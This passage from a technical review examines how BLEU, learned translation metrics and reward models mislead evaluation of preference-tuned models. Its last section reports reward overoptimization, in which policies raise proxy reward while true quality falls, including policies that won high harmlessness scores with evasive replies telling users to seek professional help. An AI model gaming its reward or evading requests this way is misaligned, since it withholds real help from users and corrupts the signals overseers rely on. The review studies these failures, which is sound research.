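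Song and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and three human annotators to compare PRO's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders and chose PRO's response 55.0% of the time and the preferred one 40.6%. The annotators chose PRO's response 22.5% of the time and the preferred one 21.25%, and called the rest ties. These human percentages would fit a sample of only 80 comparisons, with 18 wins and 17 losses for PRO, so they show no clear winner. The annotators found PRO's responses about as good as the preferred ones, even though PRO's averaged 21.54 on BLEU and the preferred ones, which are the BLEU references, would score 100. The annotators did not compare PRO with CoH or DPO, so their choices don't show which training method was best.

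The references themselves may be poor, because a preferred response only has to be better than one alternative. According to *TokenRatio* (2026), the dataset's own documentation warns against using it for supervised fine-tuning of dialogue agents, yet BLEU scores a model by how closely its output matches the dataset's responses. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) found that reward models sometimes scored the preferred response below the rejected one. The paper attributes this to the reward models, but some of the preferred responses may also be weak.

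### BLEU in more recent papers

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) were still using BLEU to measure text quality on HH-RLHF. In *HPS*, they trained Llama3-8B with a method that focuses on rejected responses that are hard to tell from the preferred one. Their tuned models and the SFT baseline all scored between 0.220 and 0.232 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the researchers sampled five responses and reported the best score on each metric.

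| Model | BLEU | Evaluation reward | Human quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.220 | 0.425 | 3.63 |
| DPO with full rankings | 0.230 | 0.430 | 3.69 |
| DPO with pairs | 0.230 | 0.431 | 3.82 |
| DPO with HPS | 0.232 | 0.430 | 3.93 |

An AI judge preferred DPO with HPS in 58.7% of comparisons and DPO with pairs in 13.6%, although their BLEU scores differed by only 0.002. The human scores also favoured HPS, but by a smaller margin. HPS scored very slightly lower on the evaluation reward, which was therefore no more informative than BLEU. Using a separate reward model for evaluation is a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee a metric that can distinguish between good models.

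AI judges now do at least some of this work. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) measured how often a judge preferred a model's responses to HH-RLHF prompts over the dataset's preferred responses. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) had a judge compare models on 500 HH-RLHF prompts and counted a win only if the judge gave the same verdict with the responses in either order. *TokenRatio* used BLEU for another purpose, comparing five responses to the same prompt with one another and treating low overlap as a sign of diversity.

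### BLEU as a training signal

By 2025, many researchers regarded overlap metrics as a poor guide to the quality of long responses. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) repeats this view and cites several earlier studies in support. The best evidence against this view came from Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), who found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU could predict human choices between chat responses and worked as a reward for training.

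Their first experiment used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models. Arena has no reference answers, so the researchers had other language models write some. They then took the response with the higher BLEU score as the preferred one. They excluded ties, so random guessing would have matched users' choices 50% of the time.

| Way of choosing the better response | Agreement with users |
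|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8B parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27B parameters | 77.6% |

Chang and colleagues report 75.6% for the larger reward model in their introduction but 77.6% in section 2.2, beside the other results. The table uses the second figure. With either figure, BLEU came within four points of this model, which was trained on human preferences. BLEU also scored nine points above a rule based only on length.

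BLEU can rank responses correctly because strong references contain correct facts and follow the requested format. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference had a heading for each language and gave 6.1 billion. A response with both languages and the right figure scored 0.18, and one that gave 6.955 billion scored 0.10. Both scores are low, but only their order matters here.

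The researchers then trained models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of $K$ responses to the same prompt, in this case eight, and compares each one's reward $R_k$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_k$ more probable and those with a negative $A_k$ less probable. As in the Arena test, BLEU only needs to rank responses to the same prompt.

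Chang and colleagues selected 5,000 training prompts from a pool of 50,000, choosing those on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. Most of these involved writing, a task where BLEU had agreed well with users. Each prompt in the pool had one reference answer. People wrote a little under half of these answers, and a language model wrote the rest. The researchers compared BLEU with the 8B reward model, with random rewards, and with SFT on the same references. The scores below are averages over four chat benchmarks, all marked by an AI judge.

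| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, same number of steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Because BLEU was the training signal, the judge's scores are more independent evidence than a rise in BLEU would have been. Training with random rewards barely changed Qwen2.5-7B, so the gain was not a side effect of running GRPO. When trained with BLEU as the reward, that model scored within a point of the version trained with the reward model on three benchmarks and six points below it on MT-Bench.

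The advantage over SFT is less certain. SFT's score of 40.0 on Qwen2.5-7B comes from a single pass through the data, and it rose to 45.8 when SFT ran for as many steps as GRPO. SFT also beat BLEU by almost four points on Qwen2.5-3B. Much of the benefit may therefore come from good references, regardless of the training method.

### How far the BLEUBERI result extends

Two annotators also compared responses from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts. Both were co-authors of the paper, but they had not set up the task or seen any outputs beforehand, and did not know which model wrote which response. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the second in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the other model's response in the remaining 47.5%, so if more than 5% of the comparisons were ties, that model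 won more often than the BLEU-trained one. Where both annotators stated a preference, Cohen's kappa was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study makes a large gap between the models unlikely but does not show that they are equal.

A check of factual claims against web search results was more favourable to the BLEU-trained model. It scored 89.0 on LongFact and 54.2 on AskHistorians, while the model trained with a reward model scored 87.0 and 50.5. The two scored nearly the same on FreshQA. The check doesn't measure whether the claims answer the question.

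Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) obtained worse results for BLEU. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, they compared Chang and colleagues' released models with their own, which they trained with a reward model. Their Qwen2.5-7B model that did not reason before answering scored 48.4 on AlpacaEval 2, while the BLEU-trained one scored 29.5. On creative writing, the scores were 50.7 and 42.8. The two groups used different training prompts, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

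The BLEU-trained Qwen model led on ArenaHard v2, 12.8 to 8.8. But Chang and colleagues published the same 12.8 using a different judge, and the Llama model's 2.4 also matches their score. Bhaskar and colleagues may have copied these scores instead of rerunning the test. If so, the lead comes from comparing scores given by different judges and means little.

When Chang and colleagues sorted 18,219 Arena comparisons by subject, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. BLEU measures text overlap, so in mathematics it can give a low score to a correct expression written in a different form and a high score to a wrong solution that copies most of a right one.

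The choice of references also matters, and a highly ranked model does not necessarily write useful ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 difficult prompts with references from different sources. The dataset's original references led to an average score of 45.3, and those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to 42.4. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro led to only 34.6, barely above the untrained model's 34.3, although Gemini was the highest-ranked of these models on Chatbot Arena. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, more than twice as long as Claude's, while training capped responses at 512. In the agreement test, too, BLEU predicted users' choices less well when references and responses differed more in length.

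The choice of prompts had a similar effect. Training on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU scores gave 45.3, a random selection gave 40.7, and the prompts with the highest initial scores gave 33.4, which was below the starting model's score.

### Which claim about overlap survives

*BLEUBERI* shows that word overlap can carry some information about the quality of open-ended responses, but this does not justify the way Song and colleagues reported BLEU. In the Arena test and in GRPO, BLEU compared responses to the same prompt, and it worked well only with suitable references. The PRO table instead averages BLEU over thousands of prompts, each with one reference of uncertain quality. A model that has learned the style of those references can score slightly higher on every prompt, and averaging will not remove that advantage.

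Both papers are consistent with the claim that overlap can help pick the better of several responses to the same prompt, if the references are accurate and of similar length and the task's correct answers all look fairly similar. However, a higher average BLEU on HH-RLHF is not good evidence of a better assistant. Neither paper tested whether better references would also make the average reliable. Testing that would require scoring models such as PRO and CoH against several strong references and comparing the ranking with human choices.

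## Translation systems tuned and tested with related metrics

Many translation researchers no longer trust BLEU and use metrics trained on human ratings instead. They also use these learned metrics to filter training data, label preference pairs and choose a system's final output. The training signal and the overlap score often moved in different directions in the summarization and chat papers, but in translation the training signal and the reported metric often rise together, sometimes only because they share the same errors.

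### Metrics that learn from human ratings

A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. It computes a score $\hat{q}$ from the source text $x$, the translation $h$ and usually a reference translation $r$:

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h, r).$$

COMET and MetricX are two families of such metrics. xCOMET, which belongs to the COMET family, also detects individual errors. BLEURT uses only the translation and the reference. Quality estimation needs no reference, so it can score a translation of any new text. CometKiwi is a quality estimation metric in the COMET family, while xCOMET and MetricX work with or without a reference.

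Like BLEU, chrF measures overlap with a reference translation, but it counts shared runs of characters instead of words. A learned metric can give a high score to a correct translation whose wording differs from the reference. But learned metrics also have errors, and metrics with similar training data and architectures may share them.

### Preference pairs labelled by metrics

In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) used learned metrics in place of human preference labels. They started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model trained to imitate human translations. They argued that imitation limits a model to the quality of its references, which are sometimes flawed. On translations into English, one metric scored ALMA's output above the human reference 73% of the time.

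The researchers took 2,009 sentences per language pair from FLORES-200, a dataset of human translations. The pairs combined English with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, in both directions. Each source sentence had three translations: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. Two large metrics, KIWI-XXL (a version of CometKiwi) and XCOMET, scored all three without comparing them to a reference. The translation with the highest average score became the preferred response $y_w$, the one with the lowest became the dispreferred response $y_l$, and the researchers discarded the third. They also added about 2,000 sentences with human preferences, which hardly changed the results.

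Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) then trains the model on these pairs. If $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and dispreferred translations, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}[\ell_w].$$

Like PRO's, this loss combines a preference term with an imitation term. The preference term adapts the DPO loss but needs no reference model, which saves memory and time.

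The paper labelled its training pairs with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET and also used them as two of the three metrics in its main results. The third, KIWI-22, is a smaller CometKiwi model. Results for BLEU and COMET-22, which need reference translations, are in an appendix. The table gives averages for translation from English. ALMA-R is the model trained with CPO, and the last row covers the winning systems from competitions at WMT, an annual machine translation conference.

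| System | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET | COMET-22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 82.66 | 92.76 | 87.00 | 31.87 |
| ALMA with DPO on the same pairs | 82.07 | 92.25 | 86.77 | 30.87 |
| ALMA-R | **85.74** | **94.05** | 87.74 | 27.03 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 87.68 | 33.23 |
| WMT winners | 84.81 | 93.78 | **88.40** | **38.98** |

ALMA-R ranks first on the two metrics used to label its training data and last on BLEU. Xu and colleagues concluded that it matches or exceeds GPT-4 and the WMT winners, and advised researchers to stop relying on BLEU for strong systems.

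Their appendix has a table that converts a difference in metric scores into the chance that people would agree with the metric about which system is better. By that table, ALMA-R's gain of 3.08 points on KIWI-XXL means an over 90% chance that people would prefer it to ALMA, but its loss of 4.84 points on BLEU means an over 85% chance that they would prefer ALMA. These predictions contradict each other, so at least one of the conversions must be wrong in this case.

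### What the CPO controls rule out

Xu and colleagues tested for this risk in several ways. They first relabelled the training data with each of the two metrics alone and trained a model on each set of labels. On each metric, the model trained on that metric's labels scored highest, but it beat the model trained on the other's labels by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, whereas the gains over ALMA were 0.8 to 3.2 points. The gains over ALMA are therefore unlikely to come from an error peculiar to one metric, but an error common to both would produce the same result.

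BLEURT, which is outside the COMET family, also rose, from 75.02 to 76.04 for translation out of English and from 73.96 to 74.79 for translation into English. The researchers also argued that metrics are hard to exploit, because DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred data had not consistently raised the scores. This argument is weak, because the failure of those two methods is little evidence of how a more successful method raises the scores.

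The best evidence comes from four bilingual raters, who scored 400 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations on a scale from 0 to 6 without knowing which model produced each translation. ALMA-R averaged 5.16 and ALMA 4.86. The raters scored ALMA-R higher in 37.5% of the pairs, ALMA higher in 22.2%, and the two equally in the rest. BLEU for Chinese-to-English had fallen from 25.46 with ALMA to 23.23 with ALMA-R, so it ranked the better model lower.

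The ratings support the claim of a real improvement over ALMA in translation from Chinese into English. The raters did not score translations by GPT-4 or the WMT winners, so the ratings do not support the comparison with those systems. They also do not cover translation out of English, where BLEU fell most, for example from 32.38 to 26.32 from English into Czech.

### Direct and indirect interference

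Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, gave a formal definition of metric interference. Normally a metric scores a translation $h(x)$ that it had no part in producing. Under interference, the score becomes

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}\big(x,\, h(x;\mathcal{M}'),\, r\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}'$ is a metric that influenced the translation. It can be $\mathcal{M}$ itself or a metric that is spuriously correlated with it, meaning that the two agree for reasons other than the quality of the translation.

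Interference is direct when a metric $\mathcal{M}'$ is used to choose among finished translations at test time. It is indirect when the metric has influenced the model's weights $\theta$ through the training data or objective, so that the translation is $h(x;\theta(\mathcal{M}'))$. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to be stronger. They class preference tuning, including CPO, as indirect but did not test it, and they note a lack of the human ratings needed to do so.

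Other work suggests that indirect interference can also be severe. Pombal and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2023), who found that models optimized for BLEURT can produce absurd translations that score highly, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2024), who reported inflated metric scores with CPO.

### Choosing translations by metric

To test direct interference, Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 translations of each text from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and chose one by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. This method treats the candidates as references for one another. From a set $H$ of candidates, it selects the one with the highest average score:

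$$h^* = \arg\max_{h\in H}\ \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h'\in H}\mathcal{M}(x,h,h').$$

The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. These results are for English-to-Chinese translation, and lower MetricX scores are better.

| Selected by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 43.23 | **44.46** | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
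| chrF | **43.45** | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | **88.38** | 72.55 | **87.95** | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | **74.33** | 87.61 | **1.29** |

Selecting by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48 and BLEU by 4.25. Selecting by BLEURT produced the highest BLEURT score and slightly lowered COMET. A paper that selected by COMET would have shown an improvement if it reported xCOMET or MetricX, and a small loss if it reported BLEURT. In the other three directions tested (English to German, German to English and Chinese to English), selecting by either COMET or BLEURT raised all the learned metrics.

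Scores for individual texts show where the conflict comes from. When Pombal and colleagues compared Tower-v2-7B with its 70-billion-parameter version, without using a metric to select either model's translations, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of texts. When translations were selected with COMET, the two metrics agreed for about 63% of texts, and in roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. They found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT24, the 2024 translation competition.

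Selecting translations with an AI judge also raised that judge's score while lowering COMET. In Chinese-to-English translation, selecting with Prometheus 2, an open model built for evaluation, raised its average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78. Selecting with InstructScore, another model-based judge, raised its score from −6.07 to −4.86 and lowered COMET to 81.00.

### Choosing training data by metric

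Indirect interference was milder in Pombal and colleagues' second experiment. They trained several versions of Gemma-2B, a small general-purpose model, each on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They trained one version on a random sample and the others on the examples that scored highest on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX, all run without reference translations. The three metrics selected almost entirely different examples.

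From English to Chinese, each metric was highest for the model trained on data selected with that metric. But filtering also improved scores on most of the other metrics. With CometKiwi filtering, COMET rose from 76.78 to 79.28 and BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16. The filtering did not use BLEU, so the rise in BLEU is much better evidence of improvement than a rise in CometKiwi would be.

The other three directions showed even less sign of self-preference. The CometKiwi-filtered model came first in 26 of 27 rankings (nine metrics per direction), including those by the reference-free versions of xCOMET and MetricX. In English-to-German translation, filtering by xCOMET raised xCOMET's own reference-free score from 61.23 to 63.00 but lowered COMET from 69.34 to 65.46 and chrF from 50.75 to 39.61. A metric's score can therefore rise despite a large loss of quality, even when the metric influences the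 model only indirectly.

### Why changing the metric may not help

A common precaution is to tune with one metric and report another. Suppose that the first metric's score is the sum of three parts: the translation's real quality, an error shared with the second metric, and an error of its own. If the parts are independent and have the same distribution, a translation that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better in quality. The second metric is expected to score it 2 points above average, and half of that gain will be false because it comes from the shared error.

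Two metrics can correlate because both are accurate, so correlation alone cannot show whether they share errors. On the English–Chinese test, COMET had a correlation of 0.75 with BLEURT and 0.67 with chrF, yet chrF scores fell sharply when translations were selected with COMET. How much it helps to test with a different metric from the one used for tuning depends on how closely the two metrics' errors are related.

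Overlap metrics are less closely related to COMET, but they can err in the opposite direction by understating gains. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models and kept the one KIWI-22 scored highest. On widely used languages, BLEU and chrF++ (a variant of chrF) rose up to about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly, while the learned metrics kept rising. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English–Japanese texts for each model from 0 to 100. Selecting from 1,024 candidates raised the 7B model's average rating from 44.66 to 67.42 and the 72B model's from 69.42 to 74.58.

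In English-to-Icelandic translation, the learned metrics also rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, but BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found that many of the selected translations mixed in unrelated languages such as Chinese. The drop in the overlap metrics here reflected a real failure that the learned metrics missed.

 

Tan and colleagues also reproduced a system trained by reinforcement learning with KIWI-XL, a version of CometKiwi, as its reward. On English-to-Chinese translation, the 7B system scored 78.01 on xCOMET and 27.8 on BLEU, while Qwen2.5-7B without this training scored 73.62 and 35.2. CPO showed the same pattern, and this result is equally hard to interpret without human ratings.

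### Correcting the scores with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues' remedy, MintAdjust, needs no human ratings and estimates the scores the interfering metric would have given without interference. It trains a regression model on translations from a system that did not use the metric, predicting the metric's score for each text from the scores of other metrics. It then applies the model to the affected system's translations and replaces the inflated scores with the predictions.

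The test case was a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR decoding at WMT24. Automatic metrics had ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters had not. MintAdjust predicted COMET scores from chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. The researchers measured agreement with human ratings using soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how much confidence the metric scores and the human ratings each give that one system is better than another, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

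| Metric | All pairs with Tower-v2 | Pairs with other strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | **0.8278** | **0.6846** |

The correction made almost no difference across all pairs and a small difference among strong systems. Switching from COMET to xCOMET or MetricX gave slightly worse results. MintAdjust is limited because its inputs include learned metrics that share some of COMET's distortion. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656, but this figure may be optimistic because the researchers compared many versions on the same test data.

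### Human ratings at WMT25 and after

The organizers of the 2025 competition tried to limit interference by averaging several metrics, which for most language pairs were CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX and two AI judges (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). They warned that some teams had optimized their systems for these metrics, that some had used the AI judging method as a reward, and that learned metrics correlate with one another.

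Shy-hunyuan-MT, a preference-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that it performed considerably below the top systems in the human evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not specially tuned for the competition, beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. The automatic scores for English to Egyptian Arabic translation show how averaging could favour Shy-hunyuan-MT.

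| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | **0.658** | 0.552 |
| xCOMET | **0.388** | 0.267 |
| MetricX (closer to 0 is better) | **−5.7** | −7.6 |
| AI judge, Command A | 76.3 | **79.5** |
| AI judge, GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | **84.5** |

All three learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead and both AI judges put Gemini ahead. The average placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini eighth.

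The fall in the human ranking is consistent with metric interference, but the competition did not compare the model with an otherwise identical one tuned without metrics. Systems tuned with metrics can still translate well. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system among open models of up to 20 billion parameters, and human raters ranked Algharb, which combined preference tuning with MBR decoding and quality estimation, first for English-to-Chinese translation.

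Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used the WMT25 human ratings to test ways of choosing among translations. For each of about 200 texts in two directions, they sampled eight systems' translations and ranked them. KIWI-XXL, one of the metrics used to label the CPO data, was the best of the six learned metrics tested, but its Kendall's tau with the human ranking, multiplied by 100, was only 5.2 from English to Chinese and 8.6 from English to Russian. The best AI judges, which compared translations in pairs, reached 23.1 and 30.8.

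Interference may explain part of KIWI-XXL's poor result, since some competing systems had used related metrics. The human ratings were also noisy, which limits how well any metric can do. Annotators' scores correlated at only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge to select their WMT26 translations, so a high score for those translations from that judge, or from one with similar errors, would also be subject to direct interference.

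## Reward that rises in training while independent ratings fall

RLHF trains a policy to raise its score on a reward model, so the score normally rises whether or not the responses improve. When researchers also collected ratings from a source not used in training, those ratings often rose at first, then levelled off or fell while the reward kept rising.

### Labellers' preferences under weaker KL penalties

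Stiennon and colleagues tested this on their Reddit summaries. They used PPO to train policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. A weaker penalty allows heavier optimization. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit posters.

Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labellers' preference fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became anti-correlated. A paper that reported only the reward would have ranked the most heavily optimized policies first.

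A reward model can have this problem and still do well on ordinary comparisons. The final 6.7B reward model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, well below the human rate. Such an error lowers test accuracy only slightly, but it matters much more in training because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

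### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring these curves precisely takes a great many human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model tuned to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. Because the proxies were trained only on the gold model's labels, any gap between the proxy and gold scores comes from the proxies' errors.

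They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the proxy picks its favourite. The policy's weights stay the same, but its output distribution shifts by a known KL distance:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. If $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, the gold score $R$ closely followed

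$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

The initial policy scores 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant unrelated to the KL penalty. A higher $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a higher $\beta$ means an earlier decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

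The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. That gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

With the invented values $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 0.80, where $d = 2$ and the KL distance is 4. Solving the KL formula for $n$ gives about 147 responses.

| Responses to choose from | $d$ | Gold score (invented coefficients) |
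|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.60 |

Choosing from 22,000 responses is hardly better than choosing from 6, though the proxy would score the chosen response much higher. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d^*$.

One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

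### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. A response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ then has an expected gold score of

$$\hat{x}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The fraction is never negative, so noise of this kind slows the rise of the gold score without reversing it. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

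Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold scores. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance.

The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, did not help much either. At any given KL distance, policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL distance than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so a distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

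Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far more preference data raises the peak. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. They also proved a limit for a simplified setting in which gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL budget of $K$, no policy can gain more than

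$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger KL budget cannot raise the limit, but more data can.

The experimental results were consistent with this. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Over the 500-fold increase in data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train any policies.

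### What a synthetic standard leaves out

A gold model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and these experiments cannot detect its errors. If the gold model learned from its labellers to reward answers that only look right, its proxies will learn the same, and a policy that exploits the flaw will raise both scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the measured gap leaves out this part of the problem. The question about holes and water hints at this. The proxy picked an answer about potholes from 30,000 responses, and the gold model scored it 0.55, above "A sponge".

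The fitted coefficients are also specific to the models and prompts used, so another team cannot use them to decide when to stop training. The rise and fall is unlikely to be an artefact of using a model as the standard, since Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with human labellers.

### Two reward models from one dataset

A cheaper check works like a test set. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic paper behind the HH-RLHF dataset. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first reward model and scored them with the second.

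The two reward models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave the policy higher scores than the second did. Larger reward models were more robust. For much of training, the reward also rose roughly linearly with $d$, and that line doesn't show where the two scores begin to differ.

This test finds only the errors that the two halves of the data do not share. Bai and colleagues warn that both reward models may fail in the same way, and an earlier stage of their project shows how that could happen. The team had collected harmlessness data by asking crowdworkers to pick the *more harmful* of two responses, so the data contained little about what a very good answer to a sensitive request looks like. Some policies earned very high harmlessness scores with evasive replies, such as telling users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they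 expressed any displeasure. Splitting the data would probably not have exposed this, because both halves would have lacked the same examples.

In human comparisons, crowdworkers' ratings improved during RLHF, but by less than the reward model's scores predicted. To correct this, the team collected new comparisons of the latest policies' responses and retrained the reward model on them. In a controlled test with equal-sized datasets of about 44,000 comparisons, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on newer responses.

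### Over-optimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is vulnerable to overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

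With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. Under loose constraints, the models did best after seeing about 25% of the data, then got worse. The 1B model declined almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Evaluating only the final checkpoint could therefore miss a method's best result, or rank two methods by how far past its peak each one is.

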